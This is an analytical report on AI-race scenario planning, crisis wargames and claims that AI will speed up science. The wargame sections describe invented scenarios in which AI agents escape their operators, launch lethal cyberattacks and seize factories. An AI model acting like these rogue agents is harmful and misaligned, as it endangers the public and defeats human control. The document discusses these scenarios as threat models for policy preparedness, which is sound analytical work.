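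CFG at first assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. Some of the feedback from twenty outside experts suggested that a long stand-off was also plausible, so CFG wrote an ending for each. It considered giving every scenario a probability but decided against it.

The method's great strength is producing combinations nobody would have thought of, but a single rule can also discard important ones. One of CFG's rules discards any future in which a single developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else and the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, unless there is an international agreement. Taken literally, this includes a future in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead, because the best American developer is then behind. CFG probably did not intend this, but a secret Chinese lead is one of the surprises an American planner would most want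 to consider.

None of the nine questions covers whether a lead is hidden. CFG also left out a question about decisive strategic advantage, which it defined as the ability to undermine nuclear deterrence, because it thought superintelligence would probably provide that advantage anyway. Someone who agrees with Fearon that nuclear retaliation would be very hard to defeat would want to include that question.

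Adding a question about secrecy would double the number of combinations to 1,024, but analysts would also have to record what each side believes, because rivals can disagree about who is ahead. If each of two governments either believes or doesn't believe that the other has a decisive lead, there are four possible sets of beliefs for every state of the world.

The Canadian workshop that Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe used a simpler version. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and Canada's Privy Council Office brought together about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry in Ottawa. The organisers used three variables: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier and how far apart they are. They drew five trajectories for the speed of improvement, from a complete stall to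 exponential growth.

The organisers picked five scenarios to bring out neglected security risks, rather than work through every combination. The scenarios range from a stall in AI progress to an uncontrollable superintelligence. This is a sensible way to spend one day with busy officials, but the scenarios can't show which risks are most likely, because the organisers did not choose them for that purpose.

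### Writing the story in order

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027*, is a story with dates. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they started from the present, wrote the first few months, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the result and started again, many times. Once they had an ending in which the race continues, they wrote a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises. They based their guesses on background research, expert interviews and trend extrapolation.

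A writer who dates each event has to work out details that a matrix leaves vague. If a fictional company trains a new model in March, it must already have the chips and electricity, and its competitors must have had time to respond to the previous model. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. It uses its new model internally to make algorithmic progress 50 percent faster, so its lead can grow. Readers can disagree with particular steps and later check the story against events.

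But adding detail makes a story more convincing even though it makes the story less likely. If a story needs 20 things to happen, and each has a 90 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 12 percent chance of coming true. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that much of their work is guesswork and that they won't be right about everything.

Scenarios written as month-by-month stories also tell readers more than any real official would know. *AI 2027*, for example, reveals both how fast OpenBrain's secret research is going and what China's leader thinks about it. Analysts could partly correct this by retelling the same months from each government's point of view, using only what it could have learned from its spies and satellites. The two accounts might differ so much that each government's decisions would look foolish to the other.

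AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by the same team, uses a similar format for a different purpose. It is a prescriptive scenario, in which planners choose an outcome they want and work out who would have to do what, and when, to reach it. In this one, the United States and China delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow its development until the world is ready.

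Writing a recommendation as a story helps expose missing steps. If inspectors have to check a data centre in 2029, someone must build their equipment by 2028. But because the writers need the plan to work, they may make the other side more cooperative or less cunning than it would be. The AI Futures Project guarded against this by writing a branch with a covert project, but it still had to choose how big that project was and how well its owners hid it.

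### A worked example

To see how these methods fit together, suppose government B is worried about government A's AI. B's analysts decide that the two most important uncertainties are whether A can hide a lead and whether the lead would be decisive. Crossing them in a small matrix gives four futures: a visible, decisive lead (Countdown), a hidden, decisive lead (Ambush), a visible lead that isn't decisive (Ordinary Race) and a hidden lead that isn't decisive (Phantom).

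| Future | What happens | Signposts |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown (visible, decisive) | B watches A approach a decisive advantage | Each of A's models arrives sooner than the last; A starts building much better missile defences |
| Ambush (hidden, decisive) | A gains a decisive advantage before B knows about it | Chips go missing; researchers stop publishing; later, intruders appear in B's command networks |
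| Ordinary Race (visible, not decisive) | The lead is real but modest, and changes hands | B's companies match A's models within months; new defences keep up with new weapons |
| Phantom (hidden, not decisive) | B suspects a great secret project, but A's is mediocre | Chips go missing; researchers stop publishing; later, A's weapons and cyberattacks turn out to be ordinary |

Ambush and Phantom start with the same signposts, and the ones that would distinguish them may appear too late to help. So B can't count on knowing which future it is in before it has to choose a policy.

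B is considering whether to race to overtake A, sabotage A's projects, or make itself resilient enough to survive coming second. The analysts score each policy's outcome for B in each future, from 0 for a catastrophe to 100 for the best imaginable result. They give sabotage 60 in Countdown, because B knows what to attack, but only 20 in Phantom, where B would risk a war to destroy something harmless. Racing scores fairly well in Ordinary Race but poorly in Phantom, where B would cut corners on safety to catch up with a lead that doesn't matter.

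Regret is the difference between a policy's score and the best score available in the same future. In Countdown the best score is 60, so racing, which scores 50, has a regret of 10. The table gives each score with its regret in brackets, and all the scores are invented.

| Policy | Countdown | Ambush | Ordinary Race | Phantom | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50 (10) | 30 (10) | 70 (0) | 40 (35) | 35 |
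| Sabotage | 60 (0) | 20 (20) | 30 (40) | 20 (55) | 55 |
| Resilience | 40 (20) | 40 (0) | 60 (10) | 75 (0) | 20 |

If B knew how likely each future was, it could choose the policy with the highest average score. Sabotage would beat resilience only if B were at least 64 percent sure it was in Countdown, assuming the other three futures were equally likely. Racing would beat resilience only if B were at least 69 percent sure that A could not hide a lead, assuming Ambush and Phantom were equally likely. With these scores, the case for racing depends more on whether A can hide a lead than on whether a lead would be decisive.

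### Choosing without probabilities

B does not know these probabilities, and its experts may disagree about them completely. Planners call this deep uncertainty. One response is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that policy is resilience, which is best in only two of the four futures but is never more than 20 points worse than the best policy.

The same idea underlies robust decision making, a method RAND developed for choosing policies that do tolerably well across many futures. Analysts usually test a policy in hundreds or thousands of computer-generated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails badly, revise it to handle them, and test it again. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes a study that used the method to find a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies.

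B's analysts could improve their policy in the same way. Resilience does worst in Countdown, so they might also prepare for sabotage but use it only if the signposts for Countdown appeared. Suppose this combination scores 55 in Countdown, 38 in Ambush, 58 in Ordinary Race and 70 in Phantom. Its largest regret is only 12, but that depends on B reading the signposts correctly. If B misread them in Phantom and attacked, it would score 20 and have a regret of 55, the same as if it had chosen sabotage from the start.

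The result also depends on the scores. If nothing B did could protect its nuclear deterrent from a decisive AI, resilience might score only 20 in both Countdown and Ambush. Its largest regret would then rise to 40, and racing would be the better choice by this test. The analysts should therefore tell ministers which scores would change the answer, because it is more useful to debate whether submarines can stay hidden than whether resilience sounds weak. The test also gives far-fetched futures as much influence as plausible ones, so the analysts still have to decide which futures belong in the table.

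The most serious problem is that A can respond to what B does. In the table, sabotage scores 60 in Countdown because A's project is visible. If A expected sabotage, it might scatter the project over secret sites, as Iraq concealed its nuclear programme after the attack on Osirak. B would then be in Ambush, where sabotage scores 20. Racing might also lead A to hide its progress, while resilience would give A less reason to.

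A may change its behavior to defeat B's policies, a problem climate planners do not have with the atmosphere. B's analysts could add A's likely responses to the table, but they would be guessing what a frightened or ambitious government would do. They could test those guesses with a crisis game in which other people play A.

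## What have crisis games shown, and how far can scenarios be trusted?

In a crisis game, people play officials, company executives or rival governments responding to an invented emergency. Each player receives a briefing and may know things that other players don't. The players discuss the problem and decide what to do. The organisers then introduce a new event, called an inject, such as a second cyberattack or a leaked document, and the players have to decide again. Afterwards they drop their roles for a debrief, in which they explain their choices and say what they would have liked to know.

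In a written scenario, one team of writers decides what every side does, so the Chinese leaders and American executives all act as that team expects. In a game, other people make those decisions, and they sometimes do things the designers never considered.

### RAND's Day After games

RAND's "Day After AGI" games use a format that its researchers first applied to nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how they used it six times in the first half of 1995 to play out an imaginary conflict between Iran and the United States, refining their ideas as they went. The AGI version lasts two hours and needs no preparation. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 games with nine scenarios in about a year, and over 1,400 hours of play, or about 13 players per game. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

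In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) say they expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly in response to crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to legislate for in advance. They therefore run a series of games to learn what officials would need in a crisis, and keep each game short so they can ask many different people.

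The players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they recommend a response. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the facilitator asks the players to reconsider their first decisions. Some groups then discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

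*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario in which American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says its system has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

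Players had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company was right about its own system. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American AI, and suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about what would follow if China reached AGI first. Players who expected the first mover to gain an advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if the government had to skip its usual procedures. Players' views on first-mover advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

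This fits Fearon's account of the commitment problem, in which a larger expected shift in power justifies greater risks to prevent it. But the players had to decide for themselves how large the shift would be, which they could hardly settle in two hours of discussion.

### Who did it?

Robot Insurgency begins with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later in the story, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control launched the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

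RAND ran this scenario four times, starting in spring 2025 and filling 50 places in total. The first three groups had 6 officials and 33 analysts between them, and the fourth was made up of 11 current and former officials.

In the first turn, every group's response depended on whom it blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, players saw it as an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted China to join a broad coalition against them. If a rogue AI was responsible, players wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first week might have started a war with a country whose help the United States needed.

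Some measures, such as isolating infected data centres and protecting military communications, made sense whoever was to blame. Players also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines but doubted that the government knew where they all were or could switch them off. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

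The two groups that discussed the public's role could not agree on it. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

Later games with other scenarios raised similar problems. In the seven games covered by RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits American anger about AI and then attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond. OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, which suggests the concern about attribution is sensible.

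### A sudden lead in cyberspace

The Cyber Surprise scenario comes closest to depicting a secret lead. American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which automates software engineering and finds and repairs weaknesses in code. American spies have relied on those weaknesses for years, and they begin to lose access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications companies, and disrupt Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to Beijing but does not rule out a third party or an AI that has escaped its operators.

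The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* summarises RAND's findings from six sessions in 2025. Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use their remaining access to Chinese networks before they lost it. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it", and feared a lasting change in the balance of power more than retaliation. Yet the players had no reliable intelligence about LING MAO's capabilities and did not know how far comparable American models had progressed.

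In the earlier calculation about preventive attack, a state acts on weak evidence when waiting would make a strike less likely to work. The players in Cyber Surprise reasoned similarly, although nobody had given them a formula. This is some evidence that the theory describes how people think under pressure. But the designers had decided that American access to Chinese networks would disappear within days. If LING MAO had taken two years to repair those networks, the same players might have waited for better intelligence.

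RAND's newer game, Breakwater, addresses this question more directly. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game is used to study when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI, and how their beliefs about the pace of progress affect the risks they take. RAND presents its lessons from early plays as observations and hypotheses. An earlier game, Tsunami, is broader. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes players acting as national leaders who try to bring AGI into their societies while the technology changes their relations with other states.

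### Intelligence Rising

In the Day After games, all the players are on the same side, and the designers decide what China does. The players can discuss whether an offer would reassure Beijing, but none of them can accept or refuse it on China's behalf.

In Intelligence Rising, a game developed by Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge and colleagues, typically four rival teams play large technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. The game simulates years of AI development. Teams divide their resources between projects, negotiate with one another and make some moves in secret, and dice help determine whether a move succeeds. A team can therefore be wrong about who is ahead.

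The developers have published lessons from 43 games played over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that races usually develop between the companies, which talk about safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system, and the developers reported growing concern about this over time. They also found that teams often negotiate international agreements but have trouble making them last, that cybersecurity can decide who benefits from research, and that an unexpected crisis can change the course of a game.

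In one published play-through, an experienced player running China invested heavily in secret moves from the start. The first two attempts failed on dice rolls, but the investment still gave China a powerful advantage in cyber operations. The United States worked toward an agreement for six years of game time, and all the major actors eventually agreed to stop most research on new capabilities and focus on safety. A secret advantage and a broad agreement can therefore coexist under these rules, but one game is little evidence of how often they would.

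The rules may explain some of the recurring results. Intelligence Rising is designed to create race-like conditions, so it is not surprising that races develop. Its developers also want to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and a game in which nothing went wrong would do that poorly. How teams behave within a race is more informative, because nothing in the game requires a company team to tell governments one thing about safety and do another.

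### What a game is evidence of

The players in these games are not a random sample of future decision-makers. RAND looked for officials whose work involved AI or national security, then added people recommended by its experts and others who had shown an interest in the subject. Such people may take AGI more seriously than a typical cabinet would. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on games with 15 to 20 senior officials each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. These games widen the range of players, but officials who know the crisis is imaginary may still take risks they would refuse in reality, or act tougher in front of colleagues.

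The number of games is also small. If half of all possible groups would choose to escalate, four groups in a row would still do so 6 percent of the time, so a unanimous result from four games could easily exaggerate how common the choice is. Counting each player as a separate observation would not help much, because the players in a game influence one another for two hours. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a scenario about an AI-generated virus that had 119 participants but only ten groups.

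RAND has also combined results from games that used different scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games, including some of Cyber Surprise. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers another 26, in which players found no easy way to keep pace with China without worsening economic disruption at home. A concern that recurs across such different scenarios is less likely to come from one designer's plot. It could still come from the shared format, because RAND's note-takers listen specifically for missing capabilities and plans, and a group asked what it lacks will usually name something.

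Designers can also intervene when they dislike a result. In the American military exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. They had reason to continue, since thousands of troops were waiting to train. But because they had intervened, the eventual American victory was little evidence of who would have won.

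Researchers can learn more about causes by changing one fact and keeping the rest of the game the same. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, use games as experiments with large numbers of players. They can watch a player prepare an attack, receive a threat and change their mind, whereas in real life a deterred attack looks the same as one that nobody planned. RAND could similarly run two versions of Cyber Surprise, one in which access disappears in a week and one in which it lasts two years. If the true escalation rates were 60 and 40 percent, RAND would need roughly 100 games of each version, or about 2,600 people at 13 per game, to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

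Some evidence suggests that role play can help predict decisions. Kesten Green (2002) compared three ways of forecasting the outcomes of six real conflicts, mostly business and labour disputes. People given only a description chose the right outcome 28 percent of the time, and game theorists 37 percent. When groups of people, mostly students, acted out the conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 64 percent of the time. This is encouraging for games with rival teams, because the role players also had to respond to opponents. But they were choosing from a short list of outcomes in familiar kinds of dispute, and a student can probably imagine being a striking nurse more accurately than being a Chinese leader who has just learned about an American superintelligence.

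Girven describes RAND's aim as preparedness, a lower standard than prediction. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a flu pandemic beginning in China. It revealed shortages of medical equipment and confusion about which agency was in charge. Covid-19 exposed the same problems a few months later, before anyone had fixed them. Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to Beijing for an AI emergency. The US and China have since announced one, although the need for it was fairly obvious without a game.

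### Why a good story can mislead

A scenario made of likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole, as the earlier 20-step example showed. This is called the conjunction problem. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about an 11 percent chance of coming true. The table shows how quickly the probability falls.

| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
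|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

For a ten-step story to be as likely as not, each step needs a probability of about 93 percent.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) showed that professionals make this mistake. In 1982 they asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The invasion and suspension together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because whenever both happen, the suspension happens. Yet the average estimate was 0.47 percent for both and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the forecast more convincing.

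Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Each group then thought its imagined winner had a better chance. Someone who has spent two hours of a game responding to an invented Chinese breakthrough might likewise come away thinking a real one is more likely.

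Philip Tetlock describes a related problem among experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked specialists to work through different futures for countries such as Canada. As they considered each one in detail, they raised its probability, until their estimates for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100 percent. The experts most open to new ideas were affected most. As a precaution, any scenario team could easily require its final probabilities to add up to 100 percent.

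Other research is more favorable to scenarios. Paul Schoemaker (1993) tested them on business students and found that working with several contrasting scenarios tended to widen the range of outcomes the students thought possible. People are normally too sure of their forecasts, so a wider range is usually an improvement. He argued that scenarios use the appeal of a good story to counter overconfidence, which seems plausible if the stories conflict. A group that studies only a secret Chinese lead may come away more confident in that scenario, and also studying a false alarm would give it a vivid reason for doubt.

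The conjunction problem can also make people too sceptical, because the steps in a scenario may depend on one another. A critic could divide a scenario into 20 steps, give each an 80 percent chance and dismiss the result as almost impossible. But if AI really does speed up AI research, a growing lead, greater secrecy and a worried rival all become more likely together, and some of the later steps may deserve 95 percent. Different scenarios may also lead to the same outcome. Five mutually exclusive scenarios with an 11 percent chance each would give their shared outcome a 55 percent chance. A government should therefore not dismiss the possibility of war over AI just because one account of how it would start is improbable.

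### Checking a scenario against events

Most scenarios are too vague or too conditional to mark right or wrong, but *AI 2027* put dates on its events. When the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened, it calculated that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. It later put the figure nearer 75 percent. Progress that the scenario fits into one year would take about 18 months at the first rate and 16 at the second.

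This is a respectable result for a scenario that many readers considered wildly fast, but the team graded its own work. It chose which measures to include and how to combine them, and the revision from 65 to 75 percent shows that the result depends on judgment. Independent graders who chose their measures in advance would make the comparison more credible.

The score also covers the easiest part of the story to predict, because in 2025 a forecaster could still get fairly far by extending existing trends. Later events in *AI 2027* depend on a feedback loop in AI research. If that loop proved weaker than expected, the gap between the story and reality would grow wider than the 2025 pace suggests. The score measures AI progress, so it doesn't test the scenario's claims about people, such as how a president would respond to a secret breakthrough or whether China's leaders would believe a denial.

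## Would a "last invention" speed up all of science?

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Its first sentence declares that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument that made the essay famous has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
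2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".
4. So the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

People who quote Good usually drop the condition at the end of his sentence. For example, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the sentence at "need ever make". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, kept the condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but he objected that such a machine would not be a human tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. The condition is odd because people would be relying on the machine's own account of how to control it.

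Good thought someone would probably build the machine before 2000, and he was wrong about the date. Apart from the question of control, his fourth step has a gap because his definition of the machine covers only intellectual activities, and most inventions take more than thought. Even a machine that reasons better than every chemist has to wait for a reaction to finish. So even if people never needed to invent anything again, they might wait decades for some of the machine's inventions.

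### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) are optimistic about speed. They think all the discoveries and technologies we would expect by 2125 at the usual rate of progress are likely to arrive within a single decade, which may well begin before 2030.

Their case depends on how fast AI adds to the world's research effort. In their summary for Forethought, they estimate that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than twentyfold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by a few percent. Extra researchers tend to duplicate one another's work, so suppose science needs 100 times the effort to go ten times as fast. If AI's contribution equalled that of all human researchers and then kept growing twentyfold a year, it would supply that effort in about 18 months. Supplying 1,000 times the effort would take about 28 months. In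 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they expect very rapid progress even if AI never improves its own software in a loop and computing power soon stops growing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe an "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up but people and institutions don't. At ten times the speed, the United States' four-year monopoly on atomic bombs would have lasted less than five months, and the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis about 31 hours.

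In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes a similar forecast for biology and medicine, where he expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He acknowledges obstacles such as slow experiments, missing data, and laws that protect patients, but he thinks AI would find ways around many of them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic touts AI-led biology discovery* reports that in September 2026 he told the UN Security Council to expect "profound progress in the near future" on ancient diseases. His company sells the AI that is supposed to deliver this progress, though he has also called for slower AI development.

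### The time that thought can't remove

Suppose a project takes ten years, eight of them spent on thinking, reading and writing, and two spent waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first part instant, the project still takes two years. It runs five times faster, and no further improvement in AI can make it run any faster than that. In general, if AI can speed up a share f of the project's time by a factor of k, then

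speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The table gives the speed-up of the whole project.

| Share of time that AI speeds up | That share runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

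If science kept its present methods, AI would have to cut the time that research takes by at least 90 percent to fit a century of progress into a decade.

Medicine is a long way from that. Buntz (2025), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*, reports Anthropic's claim that the drug company Novo Nordisk cut the time for writing up clinical studies from over ten weeks to ten minutes, a speedup of about 10,000 times. But a new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and saving ten weeks once in a 12-year project shortens it by less than 2 percent.

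The formula treats the waiting time as fixed, but better thinking can change which experiments people need to do. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI picked candidates well enough that half succeeded, the same number of trials could yield five times as many approved drugs a year, although each drug would spend just as long in trials. Progress of this kind could be very fast when discoveries don't depend on one another, but it would be much slower when each builds on the last. Five discoveries in such a chain, each needing a three-year trial, take 15 years however many AI researchers are working on them.

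Some of the waiting is also a matter of choice. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech went from the genetic sequence of the Covid virus to an authorised vaccine in less than a year, while earlier vaccines had usually taken about ten. They overlapped the stages of testing and began manufacturing before they had the results. A government that wanted medicines developed by AI could presumably pay for the same speed again. But even Pfizer and BioNTech had to wait for enough of their tens of thousands of volunteers to catch the virus to show whether the vaccine worked.

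Faster thinking can also shift the delay to the laboratory. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute recently used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. According to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, making such viruses and finding out which ones work is now a bigger obstacle to using them as treatments than the computing. Longer genomes make this worse, because the number of designs to build and screen grows much faster than the computing needed to model them.

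Engineers face similar delays. Building a reactor takes time, and so does learning how an alloy will behave after 20 years inside one. Engineers can shorten the test by exposing the alloy to stronger radiation, but then they have to assume that the damage is the same.

### What AI did for science in 2026

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts a claimed full solution in 63 percent of the groups and a solution to special cases in another 27 percent. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published results on roughly 9 percent of them. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* very roughly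 estimates the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

Not all of the results are right. About 42 percent come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a single sign error led to the three withdrawals. OpenAI also revised 14 other papers. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects serious errors in some of the unchecked proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well.

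Even a Lean proof leaves work for people, who must check that the code states the problem they care about. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written one, though Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. In November five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. They had checked that the Lean code stated the right problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. If a model writes a paper in an afternoon and an expert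 needs three months to follow it, the time experts need limits how fast mathematics can advance.

OpenAI also chose which results to publish. A test by the research organisation Epoch AI partly avoids this problem, because an outsider picked the problems first. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 significant problems associated with Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the best of five models, GPT-6 Astra, solved two of them with a budget of $300 per problem, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts brought Astra's total to five, at a total cost of over $220,000. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, a quarter of the list in about two months, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions were in OpenAI's October release, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much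 it spent on them.

It is less clear how much this helps other sciences. The physicist Edward Witten calls the Yang–Mills proof a "very important milestone" but doubts that it will change how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory. Algorithms may matter more. On 24 November OpenAI claimed to have found the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication, which AI and scientific simulations use constantly. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the exponent as 2.25, compared with 3 for the schoolbook method. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, this would in theory mean 1,000 times fewer steps. But methods of this kind often have so much overhead that they save nothing at any practical size, and engineers have not yet tried this one on real hardware.

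AI did much worse at research without a clear test of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and $3,000 of AI credits for each question, plus computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then rejected both attempts, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

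The agents had proposed sensible ideas but tested them on tiny or artificial datasets, and they gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats and carried on. They also left more than half of their AI credits unused. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Newer models may already do better. Still, a second run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, which suggests that the problem was poor judgement rather than a quirk of one model.

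In biology, a prominent claim of an AI discovery is in dispute. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports a system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme, and picked 20 to study further. Anthropic says this would take an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed a repeating pattern beside one of the genes. Human scientists did all the laboratory work, and nobody yet knows what the system does. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that outside experts told CNN the finding was early and incremental.

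Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his group had already studied these enzymes for four years and had shared key findings with Claude while using it for work. He worries that Anthropic used those findings in training. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic denies training Claude on users' transcripts and says it knows of no earlier published work on the system. Even if Anthropic is right, the time saved was in the search. If a search normally takes two months and working out what the system does takes two years, an instant search shortens the whole project by only about 8 percent.

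### What could advance in secret

A field is likely to speed up early if researchers can check results quickly and entirely on a computer. Being able to check results this way also makes the field's progress easy to hide.

| Field | How people check a result | What they wait for | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Read the proof or run it through Lean | Very little | Nothing |
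| Software | Run it | Very little | Nothing until someone uses it |
| AI research | Train and test a model | Chips for experiments | Chips and electricity use |
| Molecular biology | Laboratory experiments | Cells to grow, DNA to arrive | Laboratories and orders for supplies |
| Medicine | Trials on patients | Months or years of follow-up | Volunteers, hospitals and regulators |
| Heavy industry | Build it | Construction and materials | Factories, in satellite photographs |

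Governments have kept mathematics secret before. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the encryption method now known as RSA. The agency revealed this only in 1997. But three academics at MIT found the method independently and made it public in 1977, so the British had it to themselves for four years. With many groups using AI, rediscovery would probably come sooner.

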